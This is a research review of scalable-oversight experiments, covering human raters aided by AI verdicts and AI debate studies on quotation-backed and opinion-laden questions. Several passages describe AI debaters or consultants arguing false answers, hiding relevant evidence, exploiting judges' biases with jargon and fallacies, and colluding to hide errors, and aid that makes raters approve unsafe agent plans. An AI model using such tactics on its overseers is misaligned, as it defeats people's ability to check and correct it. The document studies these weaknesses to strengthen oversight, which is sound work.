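| Rater always accepts the verdict | 100% | 0% | 40% | 60.5% | 90% |

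Showing raters the assistant's verdicts helps them only if the assistant is right more than about 53% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, they do worse than they would alone. Showing only the quotations is better than no help at every level of reliability, but this result depends on a small gain when the assistant is wrong, which may be due to chance.

Raters are more accurate on average when they see the assistant's verdicts than when they see only quotations, but only if the assistant is right more than about 74% of the time. A developer who chose the form of help with the best average for a reliable assistant would therefore show verdicts, even though raters catch the fewest of the assistant's mistakes that way. Even with a reliable assistant, raters who see its verdicts would be less accurate than if they accepted every one.

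These calculations assume that raters' accuracy on each kind of item stays the same as the assistant changes, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A better assistant's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and raters who notice that it is usually right may check it less.

### Practice removed the benefit

Raters who had practised no longer benefited from the quotations. After the ten-group experiment, the DeepMind team opened the quotation condition to everyone who had taken part, to collect several ratings per sentence. These raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences. Combining those votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave the study's headline result, an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided people rated the difficult sentences and 87.7% for the AI alone.

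But the unaided ratings in that comparison came from the study's first wave, and the raters with quotations had often done the task before. For a fairer comparison, a third wave drew aided and unaided raters from the same practised pool. Unaided individuals now scored 74.1% on the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%, so practice had helped them about as much as quotations had helped the earlier group. Quotations gave no further significant gain. When the AI's verdicts were used for the other sentences, overall accuracy was 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without.

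In the same wave, the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop. The DeepMind team concludes that developers will have to keep adapting the help to the raters. This matters for training chatbots on human ratings, because professional raters do the same task for months and resemble the third group more than the first.

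The team also offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus, so the harm probably isn't just due to raters not caring enough about the answer.

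### Older and newer assistants

Researchers had seen this pattern with much weaker chatbots. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge claims that other people had written about Wikipedia topics to fool readers. Sixteen workers had no help. Others read Wikipedia passages or an explanation by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and had access to the same passages. Its explanations reached the right verdict 78% of the time.

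Overall, workers who read the explanations judged 74% of claims correctly and took about a minute for each. Those who read the passages scored 73% and took two and a half minutes, and those without help scored 59%. But when the explanation was wrong, workers who read it were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read the passages and 49% for those without help. When the explanation was right, the figures were 87%, 79% and 61%, respectively.

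With these numbers in the formula, explanations give a higher average than passages only if they are right more than about 70% of the time. This is close to the 74% from the DeepMind data, although both estimates come from small groups and the agreement may be luck. Workers said that the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the passages, and that they knew too little about the topic to disagree. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed that anything needed checking.

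Newer models have not removed the problem. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, they showed raters its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model alone (37.7%). Raters gained 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

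Raters with help did no worse than unaided raters, even where the model was wrong. But the suggestions didn't help them much with the model's mistakes, which is where an overseer most needs help. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, though it doesn't meet the stricter standard of doing worse than one would unaided.

The clearest recent evidence of harm comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), a follow-up on tasks closer to AI safety, such as judging whether a model is deceiving a user or whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous. Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items and tested two forms of help. In one, raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short reason. In the other, a Gemini model split the question into smaller parts, filled in the parts it was confident about,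 and left the rest for the rater.

The help barely changed overall accuracy. The majority vote of three raters was right on 62.5% of items without help, 61.7% with the three candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided questions. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the candidate answers. On the items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided questions.

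The formula accounts for the small change in the average. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items. With the candidate answers, raters gained 7.3 points on those items and lost 16.1 points on the others, so the overall change was:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points

Shi and colleagues designed the candidate-answer method to discourage copying, by shuffling the order of the answers and hiding the model's confidence. Even so, when the model's top answer was wrong and one of the other two was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying models and 16% of the time on a set about emotional understanding. When the help took the form of questions divided into parts, raters often had little left to do. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts.

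Without help, raters correctly judged 89.7% of agents' detailed unsafe plans. Their accuracy on these plans fell to 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the divided questions, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. The help made raters more inclined to approve plans, whether safe or unsafe.

Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, not proof that the help caused the changes. They used a different model for each form of help, so the effects of the model and the method can't be separated. The models they scored alone could also search the web on two of the eight datasets, while the assistants could not. However, the drop on wrong items is large, appears with both methods, and fits what Si and colleagues and the DeepMind team found with other models and tasks.

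The DeepMind team's other idea, to ask people only about the items where the AI is unsure, has also done less well on a wider range of tasks. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points over the AI alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and raters, and on average the combinations scored 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. The idea depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, but on the three deception datasets that Xu and colleagues used, confidence was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

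### Raters who check the answer can become more confident in a mistake

The raters in these experiments had only a few minutes per item, so they might have caught more mistakes with more time. Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time in the main experiment of their AAAI 2026 paper. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions again covered law, medicine and an invented language. Experts helped write them and checked the answers.

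For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and could revise their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using chatbots, and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its own answer. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

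This guidance didn't help. Participants with it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. Accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%. In the first of two waves, the group with guidance did significantly worse, by about two percentage points, but the second wave showed no such difference.

Recchia and colleagues asked experts to review the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. In every case the experts thought at least one of the six research questions was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. But they thought this of only 39% of the research questions overall, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Participants with guidance leaned towards GPT-4's wrong answers just as much as participants without it, and they leaned towards its right answers less.

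More worryingly, participants in both groups who had seen a wrong answer from GPT-4 were, on average, more confident in it after 20 minutes of research than before. One wrote that they had found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer, so they could only conclude that it was correct. Another found a legal question too difficult and wrote that they "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

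Some of this is reasonable. Suppose an assistant is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. A careful person who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence from 75% to 79%, even when the answer is wrong. A person who finds one should lower it to 50%.

But averaged over the wrong answers, this careful person's confidence falls to about 71%. Useful research should, on average, make people less confident in wrong answers, but in the experiment it made them more confident. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants may have counted every supporting fact in the AI's favour and given too much weight to searches that found nothing.

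The experiment doesn't prove that explanation, because every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing their research. A group that researched the questions without seeing it would have shown whether the answer itself steered people wrong or whether the questions were too hard for non-experts to research in 20 minutes. The participants' comments suggest that both contributed.

If the explanation is right, it matters beyond fact-checking. Recchia and colleagues point out that a person judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth will usually know what the model claims, and may believe it before getting any help. The same problem could affect a debate judge who has already formed an opinion.

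### An earlier success that may have been deference

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot outscored both people alone and the chatbot alone. Bowman's team thought that asking the chatbot probing questions had helped.

On the factual questions, the transcripts show the opposite pattern. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. Participants who asked the chatbot nothing had the highest accuracy. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model. This fits the suggestion that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest.

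A person who answers the questions they know and accepts a chatbot's answers to the rest could do better than either would alone. Suppose the chatbot is right on 70 of 100 questions, and the person knows the answers to 30, of which the chatbot gets 21 right. The chatbot is right on 49 of the other 70, so together they get 79 right. If a better chatbot also gets all 30 of the person's questions right, the pair does no better than the chatbot alone.

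Hard questions could also explain the pattern by leading to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The transcripts can't rule this out, and Recchia and colleagues claim only that deference is likely to have contributed. But the other half of the experiment fits their account. Its stories were too long to read within the five-minute limit, so participants had no knowledge of their own to rely on, and conversation length had no significant relation to accuracy.

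### Showing raters both sides

If a single verdict makes raters too trusting, an obvious remedy is to also show them the case against it. The DeepMind team and two other groups have tried the simplest version, in which raters see one argument for each answer and neither side can reply.

Si and colleagues had ChatGPT explain both why a claim was true and why it was false. This significantly reduced over-reliance compared with a single explanation, but raters were no more accurate overall than those who read the Wikipedia passages. ChatGPT's arguments for the wrong side could be very poor at the time. For example, to refute the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons, it argued that more than one spacecraft must have visited because future missions had been proposed, and that Neptune's 14 moons contradict the claim that it has more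 than 13.

Recchia and colleagues tested the idea in their earlier experiment with 192 people, half of whom first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant. Neither group beat the chatbot alone. Reading both arguments made people more cautious about the chatbot's preferred answer. A person who began with no opinion would have moved to about 74% confidence in that answer after reading the arguments, and to about 83% without them.

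People who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and each participant saw only one such question. The arguments also made people's final confidence match their accuracy less closely.

In all three experiments, arguments for both sides avoided or reduced the harm from a wrong assistant, but they gave up some or all of the benefit from a right one. The judges were not experts, the arguments ended after one round, and the questions had two possible answers. Recchia and colleagues write that little can be concluded from their results about scalable oversight more broadly, and that stronger methods, such as debates with several rounds or expert judges, might do better. They also knew of no published test in which any method had helped human judges beat open consultancy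 with a frontier model as the consultant.

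## Do people judge more accurately after reading an AI debate?

People judge more accurately after a debate when the debaters can read a source that the judge can't. When the judge has the same information as the debaters, the gains are smaller and less certain. Many of the studies compare debate with a consultant who has to defend an assigned answer, and that baseline is much easier to beat than a good model giving its own answer.

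In the two-sided tests described so far, raters read one argument for each answer but no rebuttals. The original case for debate depends on each side attacking the other's argument.

### Why a lie might be harder to defend than to refute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two copies of a model give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. The model learns by debating itself, much as game-playing programs learn by playing themselves, and the winning side gets the reward.

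"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can't compare every destination in the world but can check how long an expedited passport takes.

The general argument for debate is that it reduces how much the judge has to check. Suppose an answer follows from ten claims, each of those from ten more, and each of these from ten simple facts, for 1,000 facts in all. If the answer is false, at least one of the first ten claims must be false, and the debater on the true side names it. The opponent has to defend that claim with ten others, at least one of which is again false, and so on down to a single fact. The judge checks that fact instead of all 1,000.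 If the answer is true, a dishonest opponent can challenge any claim, but the challenge will always end at a true fact.

Irving and colleagues make this precise with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads one adviser's proof can solve the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, like a completed sudoku. If two debaters argue perfectly, the same judge can solve the problems in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes problems for which nobody knows how to write a short proof, such as working out who wins certain board games when both sides play perfectly.

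The argument depends on several conditions. The judge must answer the last small question correctly, or at least not be wrong in a predictable way, because a debater could steer the dispute towards a known bias. The debater on the true side must be able to find the false claim and explain the error. The dispute must narrow to something a person can check in reasonable time. The debaters must also compete, since two models that cooperated could hide an error from the judge. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that whether debate works in practice depends on empirical questions about people.

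The main experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a small image classifier as the judge rather than a person. Two debaters argued over which digit an image showed by taking turns revealing single pixels, and the judge saw only those pixels. With six pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without debaters to pick the pixels. Debaters could reveal misleading pixels but couldn't invent them. Several later experiments with people similarly guarantee the judge that quotations are real.

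### Judges who had not read the story

In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran two early tests with human judges, using hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, taken from the QuALITY dataset. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, people who knew a text wrote a convincing case for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole text then tried to pick the right answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but short passages that people had selected from the text did.

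*Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a round of counter-arguments, and judges again scored about the same with or without the arguments. The DeepMind fact-checking study later similarly found that quotations helped a little and a one-turn debate did not.

Michael and colleagues returned to QuALITY in 2023 with a design that gave debate a better chance. People with competitive debating experience argued the two sides. The judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted, and could continue the session until satisfied, with a small penalty for each extra turn. For comparison, other judges questioned a human consultant who defended one assigned answer.

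In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, a statistically significant difference, and the debates were only 68% as long as the consultancies. The researchers attributed 46% of the errors in debate to mistakes by the honest debater, and 52% of the errors in consultancy to consultants keeping the relevant evidence from the judge.

These judges started with almost no information, and debate raised their accuracy from about 50% to 84%. The judges in the 2022 tests already had some access to the text, and their debates lasted one or two turns. The baselines also differed, since Parrish and colleagues compared debate to judging without arguments and Michael and colleagues compared it mainly to consultancy. The two results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that debate helps a judge who knows almost nothing about the text,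 if the exchange is long enough and the debaters are good enough.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Judges again answered QuALITY questions without seeing the story, and the software marked each quotation that matched the text. The human judges, who spent more than 1,000 hours on the study, were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

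Human judges also made fewer errors with debate than with consultancy. They stated how confident they were, and debate still produced fewer errors when Khan and colleagues discarded the least confident judgments, whatever cutoff they used. Judges were also better calibrated after a debate, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The team also made the debaters more persuasive, which raises the separate question of what happens when the wrong side argues better.

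### How much of the gain comes from the quotations?

The 28-point gain from debate reflects both the evidence judges see from a story they haven't read and the opponents' criticism of each other's use of that evidence. Consultancy also gives judges quotations, which is probably why those judges beat the unaided ones too. Debate's margin over consultancy is therefore a better measure of what the opposition adds, although the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time by design.

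The main comparisons in both studies lack a group of judges who saw only the quotations, which would help to separate the benefit of the quotations from that of the arguments. In the first test by Parrish and colleagues, selected passages alone helped judges but arguments did not, so the quotations may account for a good part of the later gains.

Hiding evidence from the judge is meant to imitate a gap in expertise, because the judge then knows less than the AI. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may be stronger than the people supervising them in ways other than access to information. For example, a rater checking a difficult proof can see every line and still not know whether it is right. Software can verify that a quotation is genuine, but it can't verify the proof's decisive step in the same way.

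### Judges who already have an opinion

Raters often have views about the topics they judge, unlike the people in the QuALITY experiments, who had no reason to care which answer about a story was true. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued both sides in the debates and also acted as the consultant.

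Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, by about 10 percentage points on COVID-19 claims (70.1% versus about 60%) and about 4 points on climate claims. The improvement was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical judges.

The 4.7 points are the difference between two groups of sceptics, one with a debate and one with a consultant, so they don't show how far anyone's opinion moved, although the abstract describes them as sceptics moving towards accurate views. The results are also only weak evidence that debate helps mainstream judges more. Mainstream judges did somewhat worse than sceptics with a consultant, and about equally well with a debate. A test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judges' beliefs gave a p-value of 0.13, so the difference between 15.2 and 4.7 points may be due to chance.

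If the pattern is real, debate gave the least help to people whose prior views were most likely to mislead them, and it mostly protected mainstream judges from consultants who argued for false claims. Either way, the comparison with a consultant doesn't show whether debate is more useful than reading an ordinary fact-check.

The team also had two language models label the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Both models found that the AIs mostly cited conflicting evidence, detecting this strategy for about two thirds of the claims in debates and about half in consultancies. Appeals to emotion were rare. Consultants defending a false answer cited conflicting evidence less often than those defending a true one, and more often urged the judge to think critically.

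### Debate on topics the judge knows little about

The newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), analysed the decisions of 507 people. It relied on the judges' own gaps in knowledge instead of hiding information from them. The topics were ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and lab-grown embryo models.

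Judges first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded exploratory research and gave up. Next they read a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each judge read only one debate, and the instructions forbade looking anything up.

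In the debate about supersonic flight, one side cited the Concorde airliner and the 1973 American ban. The other insisted that no such aircraft had worked reliably and argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Neither debater had to prove that its sources were genuine, so the judge had to decide which one to believe.

About half of the judges in the debate condition held the false general belief. Carro and colleagues sorted volunteers by their first answer and randomly dropped responses from any group that was too large, rather than recruiting people because they held the belief.

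| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55 | 66 |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61 | 70 |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 58 | 73 |
| Consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 57 | 74 |
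| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

After the debate, 19 of the 92 judges switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. This improvement is statistically significant even after correcting for the study's many comparisons. After consultancy, nearly equal numbers switched to and away from the right answer, so accuracy stayed about the same, but confidence rose 16 points. Recchia and colleagues saw a similar rise in unwarranted confidence among people who had researched a wrong answer from GPT-4.

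The final accuracy of 57.6% is low. If the 92 judges had flipped coins, they would have done at least this well about 9% of the time. The judges who began with a false general belief improved a lot but were still wrong more often than right. So the experiment shows that a debate can correct some mistaken people, but not that the judges' verdicts are good enough to train a model on.

Part of the debate group's gain may also come from its starting accuracy, which was 10 points below the consultancy group's and left more room to improve. The final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, are close enough that chance could explain the difference in groups of this size, so the case that debate beat consultancy here depends on how much each group changed. No group answered twice with nothing in between, so we also don't know how many people would have changed their answer just from being asked again.

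The study's headline gain of 16 points came from the group with the lowest starting score. People in two other conditions also read a debate and answered the same question before and after it, then joined a discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one of these groups (127 people) and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other (105 people), but neither change was statistically significant after correction. Across all three groups, 324 people went from 48.5% to 58.6%. That gain of about 10 points is a better estimate of the debate's effect than the headline figure.

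The pooled numbers also suggest when a debate would stop helping. Of the 167 people who were wrong at first, 58 (35%) switched to the right answer. Of the 157 who were right at first, 25 (16%) switched to the wrong one. If *a* is the share of judges who start out right, the change in accuracy is:

(1 − *a*) × 35% − *a* × 16%

At *a* = 50%, this is a gain of about 9.5 points. At 60%, the gain is about 4 points, and above roughly 69% the debate would make judges less accurate on average. These rates would surely differ for other questions and other people, but debate will tend to look better in a study of poorly informed judges than in a study of well-informed ones.

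One rule may also have made the debates easier to judge. Carro and colleagues required a debater with a false specific statement to argue in line with the false general one, so that the two sides wouldn't end up agreeing. A debater who has to deny that supersonic aircraft ever worked is easier to catch than one who admits that Concorde flew and misstates only the American policy. Subtle errors are usually more like the second case. The team wrote the statements itself, and no outside experts checked them.

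Carro and colleagues also tested whether what people learned carried over to a related question. After the supersonic debate, some judges were asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the 57.6% for the original question, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. The evidence is weak, because 58.4% is not significantly above chance. The uncertainty on the difference between the two conditions runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are compatible with a large loss in transfer.

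### Juries

A debater can exploit a single judge's bias, but a group of judges with different biases might be harder to fool. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining people's votes and by letting people talk to each other.

For the voting test, the researchers took 216 judgments they had already collected and sorted them into 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate but had never met. They then took each group's majority answer. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. These are the largest gains in the study, and both are statistically significant.

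But voting magnifies any change that crosses 50%. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). If a debate raises individual accuracy from 47% to 60%, the majority's accuracy rises from about 46% to about 65%. The actual gains were very close to this, at 13 points for the individuals in these groups and 19 points for the groups.

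Final accuracy is the more useful measure. Individual judges were right about 61% of the time after reading a debate, so a simple majority vote added only a point or two. Weighting votes by confidence added a few points more, but the difference between the two voting methods is only 2 groups out of 72. Group accuracy also depended on members' initial beliefs. After the debate, the majority was right 83.3% of the time in groups where most members had begun with the true general belief, and 41.7% where most had begun with the false one.

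Discussion had no measurable effect on accuracy. Among people who chatted in small groups for three to ten minutes after the debate, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another condition, one person read and answered arguments from two language models, each arguing for one of the statements. Accuracy there rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change. People in both conditions finished 13 to 15 points more confident than before the debate.

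Confidence did predict accuracy to some extent, as Khan and colleagues had also found. Among people who said they were at least 75% confident after reading a debate, 74% were right. At a threshold of 85%, the figure was 75%, but only 28% of the judgments remained. A developer could train a model only on these confident judgments, but this would discard most of the human labour, and the remaining labels would come disproportionately from questions that people find easy.

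### Model judges on the same debates

If a model could judge debates as well as a person does, developers could run far more of them. Rahman and colleagues were optimistic that models could do this. When told to adopt a human participant's demographic profile and beliefs, GPT-4o judged 78.5% of COVID-19 claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile. However, GPT-4o also wrote the debates, so the study did not test whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model.

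The title of Carro and colleagues' paper says that weaker models don't correct their judgments through debate, but the model judges' results varied by model, with no clear pattern. The judges below had no instructions about what to believe.

| Model judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
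| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer the questions, so a debate could help them little but could still lead them to abandon a correct answer. Gemma did about as well as guessing after the debate, which suggests that a judge can be too weak to follow the arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. They call this tentative because they did not vary the gap directly. It also fits poorly with their human results, because people benefited even though their gap was presumably the largest.

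In other runs the team instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while three other commercial models barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had the false belief. These figures are weak evidence about human prejudice because the instructions asked the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept to the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

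When panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies discussed a debate they were judging, lone judges who were right gave up their answer more often than lone judges who were wrong adopted the right one (25.8% versus 17.7% in panels of three). Carro and colleagues write that this could challenge the 2018 argument's premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the gap was not significant once they accounted for the judges' confidence, and it reversed when the panel contained different models with different profiles. The simpler explanation is conformity, since judges in the minority tended to join the majority whichever side was right. In the debate Irving and colleagues proposed, each side has one debater, so neither has a majority.

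Requiring the copies to agree cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and larger panels did not help significantly. Discussion did raise accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but those judges also had different assigned profiles, so it's unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of profiles mattered.

### Has any debate beaten simply asking the model?

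Recchia and colleagues noted that no published method had helped human judges beat open consultancy with a frontier model. That still appears to be true in October 2026. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues tested open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

The model judges' accuracy in the October study gives a rough idea of how well open consultancy would have worked. The five commercial models in the table above answered 85% to 93% of questions correctly before reading a debate. A person who asked one of them and accepted its answer would have done far better than the judges who read a debate (57.6%) or the best voting groups (65.3%). The study doesn't report how often Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the debates, would have answered correctly, but the team chose it because it was stronger than the judges.

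The comparison is closer when the source text is hidden. Human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues reached 88% accuracy, the same score that the model judges in Kenton and colleagues' study would have had by always accepting an open consultant's answer on questions with a hidden text. The comparison is loose, though, because the two studies used different models and question sets.

Supporters of debate can reply that this test is unfair, because a judge who accepts every answer provides no supervision. But then they need to show that debate helps on the questions the model gets wrong, and the human experiments in the table below mostly report averages over all questions.

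All gains are in percentage points and are for human judges. In the rows for Carro and colleagues, the baseline is the judges' answers before they read the debate.

| Study | Hidden evidence? | Baseline | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022), one turn | Partly: judges had not read the whole text | No arguments | None found |
| Parrish and colleagues (2022), two turns | Partly, as above | No arguments | None found |
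| Michael and colleagues (2023), human debaters | Yes | Consultant with an assigned answer | +10 (74% to 84%) |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Yes | Unaided judges | +28 (60% to 88%) |
| DeepMind fact-checking study (2025), one turn | No | Unaided raters | −2.4, not significant |
| Rahman and colleagues (2025), COVID-19 | No hidden text; claims about public facts | Consultant with an assigned answer | About +10 (mainstream +15.2, sceptical +4.7) |
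| Rahman and colleagues (2025), climate | No hidden text; claims about public facts | Consultant with an assigned answer | About +4 |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), single judges | No | Judges' own earlier answers | +16.3 (41.3% to 57.6%); about +10 over all 324 readers |
| Carro and colleagues (2026), votes weighted by confidence | No | The same groups' earlier votes | +19.4 (45.8% to 65.3%) |

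## Does assistance still help when the wrong side argues better?

Debate seems to keep helping when both sides become more persuasive, at least on questions where the judge can rely on verified quotations. When only the wrong side becomes more persuasive, judges make more mistakes, and a large enough advantage should push their accuracy below chance.

Most human experiments have avoided lopsided debates by having two copies of the same model argue the two sides. Even copies may not be equally matched, since the false answer may be easier to argue. A mismatch is more likely when the sides are different models, for instance when a developer uses a trusted older model to criticise a newer one.

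### Making both debaters more persuasive

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without training them or using the right answers. In their most effective method, best-of-N sampling, a debater writes N versions of its argument and a second model picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. Like the judge, this second model can't see the story. In a less effective method, a model criticises the draft and the debater revises it.

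They then ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of this help, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The results gave each debater an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess. If one debater's rating is *d* points higher than another's, it should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A debater with a 100-point lead in rating wins 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead wins 76%. The rating depends only on which debater the judge picks, so a developer could calculate it even for questions that nobody can answer.

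Khan and colleagues also used the answer key to calculate two more ratings for each debater, one for defending right answers and one for defending wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive. The team concludes that telling the truth is easier than lying on these questions, and that training models to win debates may make them more truthful.

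In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because best-of-N sampling helped consultants more when they were defending a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, which left more room to improve on wrong ones. So the same kind of optimization favoured the right side only when an opponent could reply. This is better evidence for the value of opposition than debate's higher average accuracy.

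The trend has other possible causes, though. The underlying model affected persuasiveness more than the sampling did, and a better model may also understand the story better and find more relevant quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater on the wrong side could invent a story in which its answer is correct.

These trends come from model judges. The main human results, 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, come from the most persuasive debaters, so they don't show whether people would have done worse with weaker ones. But the human judges' mistakes suggest that a mismatch between debaters matters. When judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater on the right side had argued poorly, usually by choosing bad quotations. Michael and colleagues had also traced many errors to poor arguing by the honest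 debater. Khan and colleagues let some judges question the debaters after each round, which might have helped them make up for a weak argument, but these judges were only as accurate as those who couldn't ask questions.

### A persuasive style on one side only

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave one side an advantage. Language models argued about who was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions. In one story, a school's star quarterback disappears because his mother has locked him in a room to keep him from playing. One debater accuses the mother, and the other accuses the quarterback of faking his disappearance. The wrong suspect in each story was the innocent character whom readers of a mystery website most suspected.

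The judges had not read the story. Each debater first recounted facts that favoured its side, then made its accusation, and finally rebutted the other side. Debaters could interpret the evidence as they liked but could not invent any. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles, each aimed at a known weakness in human judgment:

- Verbosity makes the argument longer and adds one more supporting reason.
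- Anchoring rearranges the argument to exploit people's tendency to stick with what they read first.
- Jargon uses technical or legal-sounding words that add no substance.
- Fallacies include straw men, false dilemmas and hasty generalizations.

Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 styled ones, with each of four styles applied to each side in two versions, for a total of 68 debates. Each of the 369 participants whose answers counted read one debate and chose a culprit, earning a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

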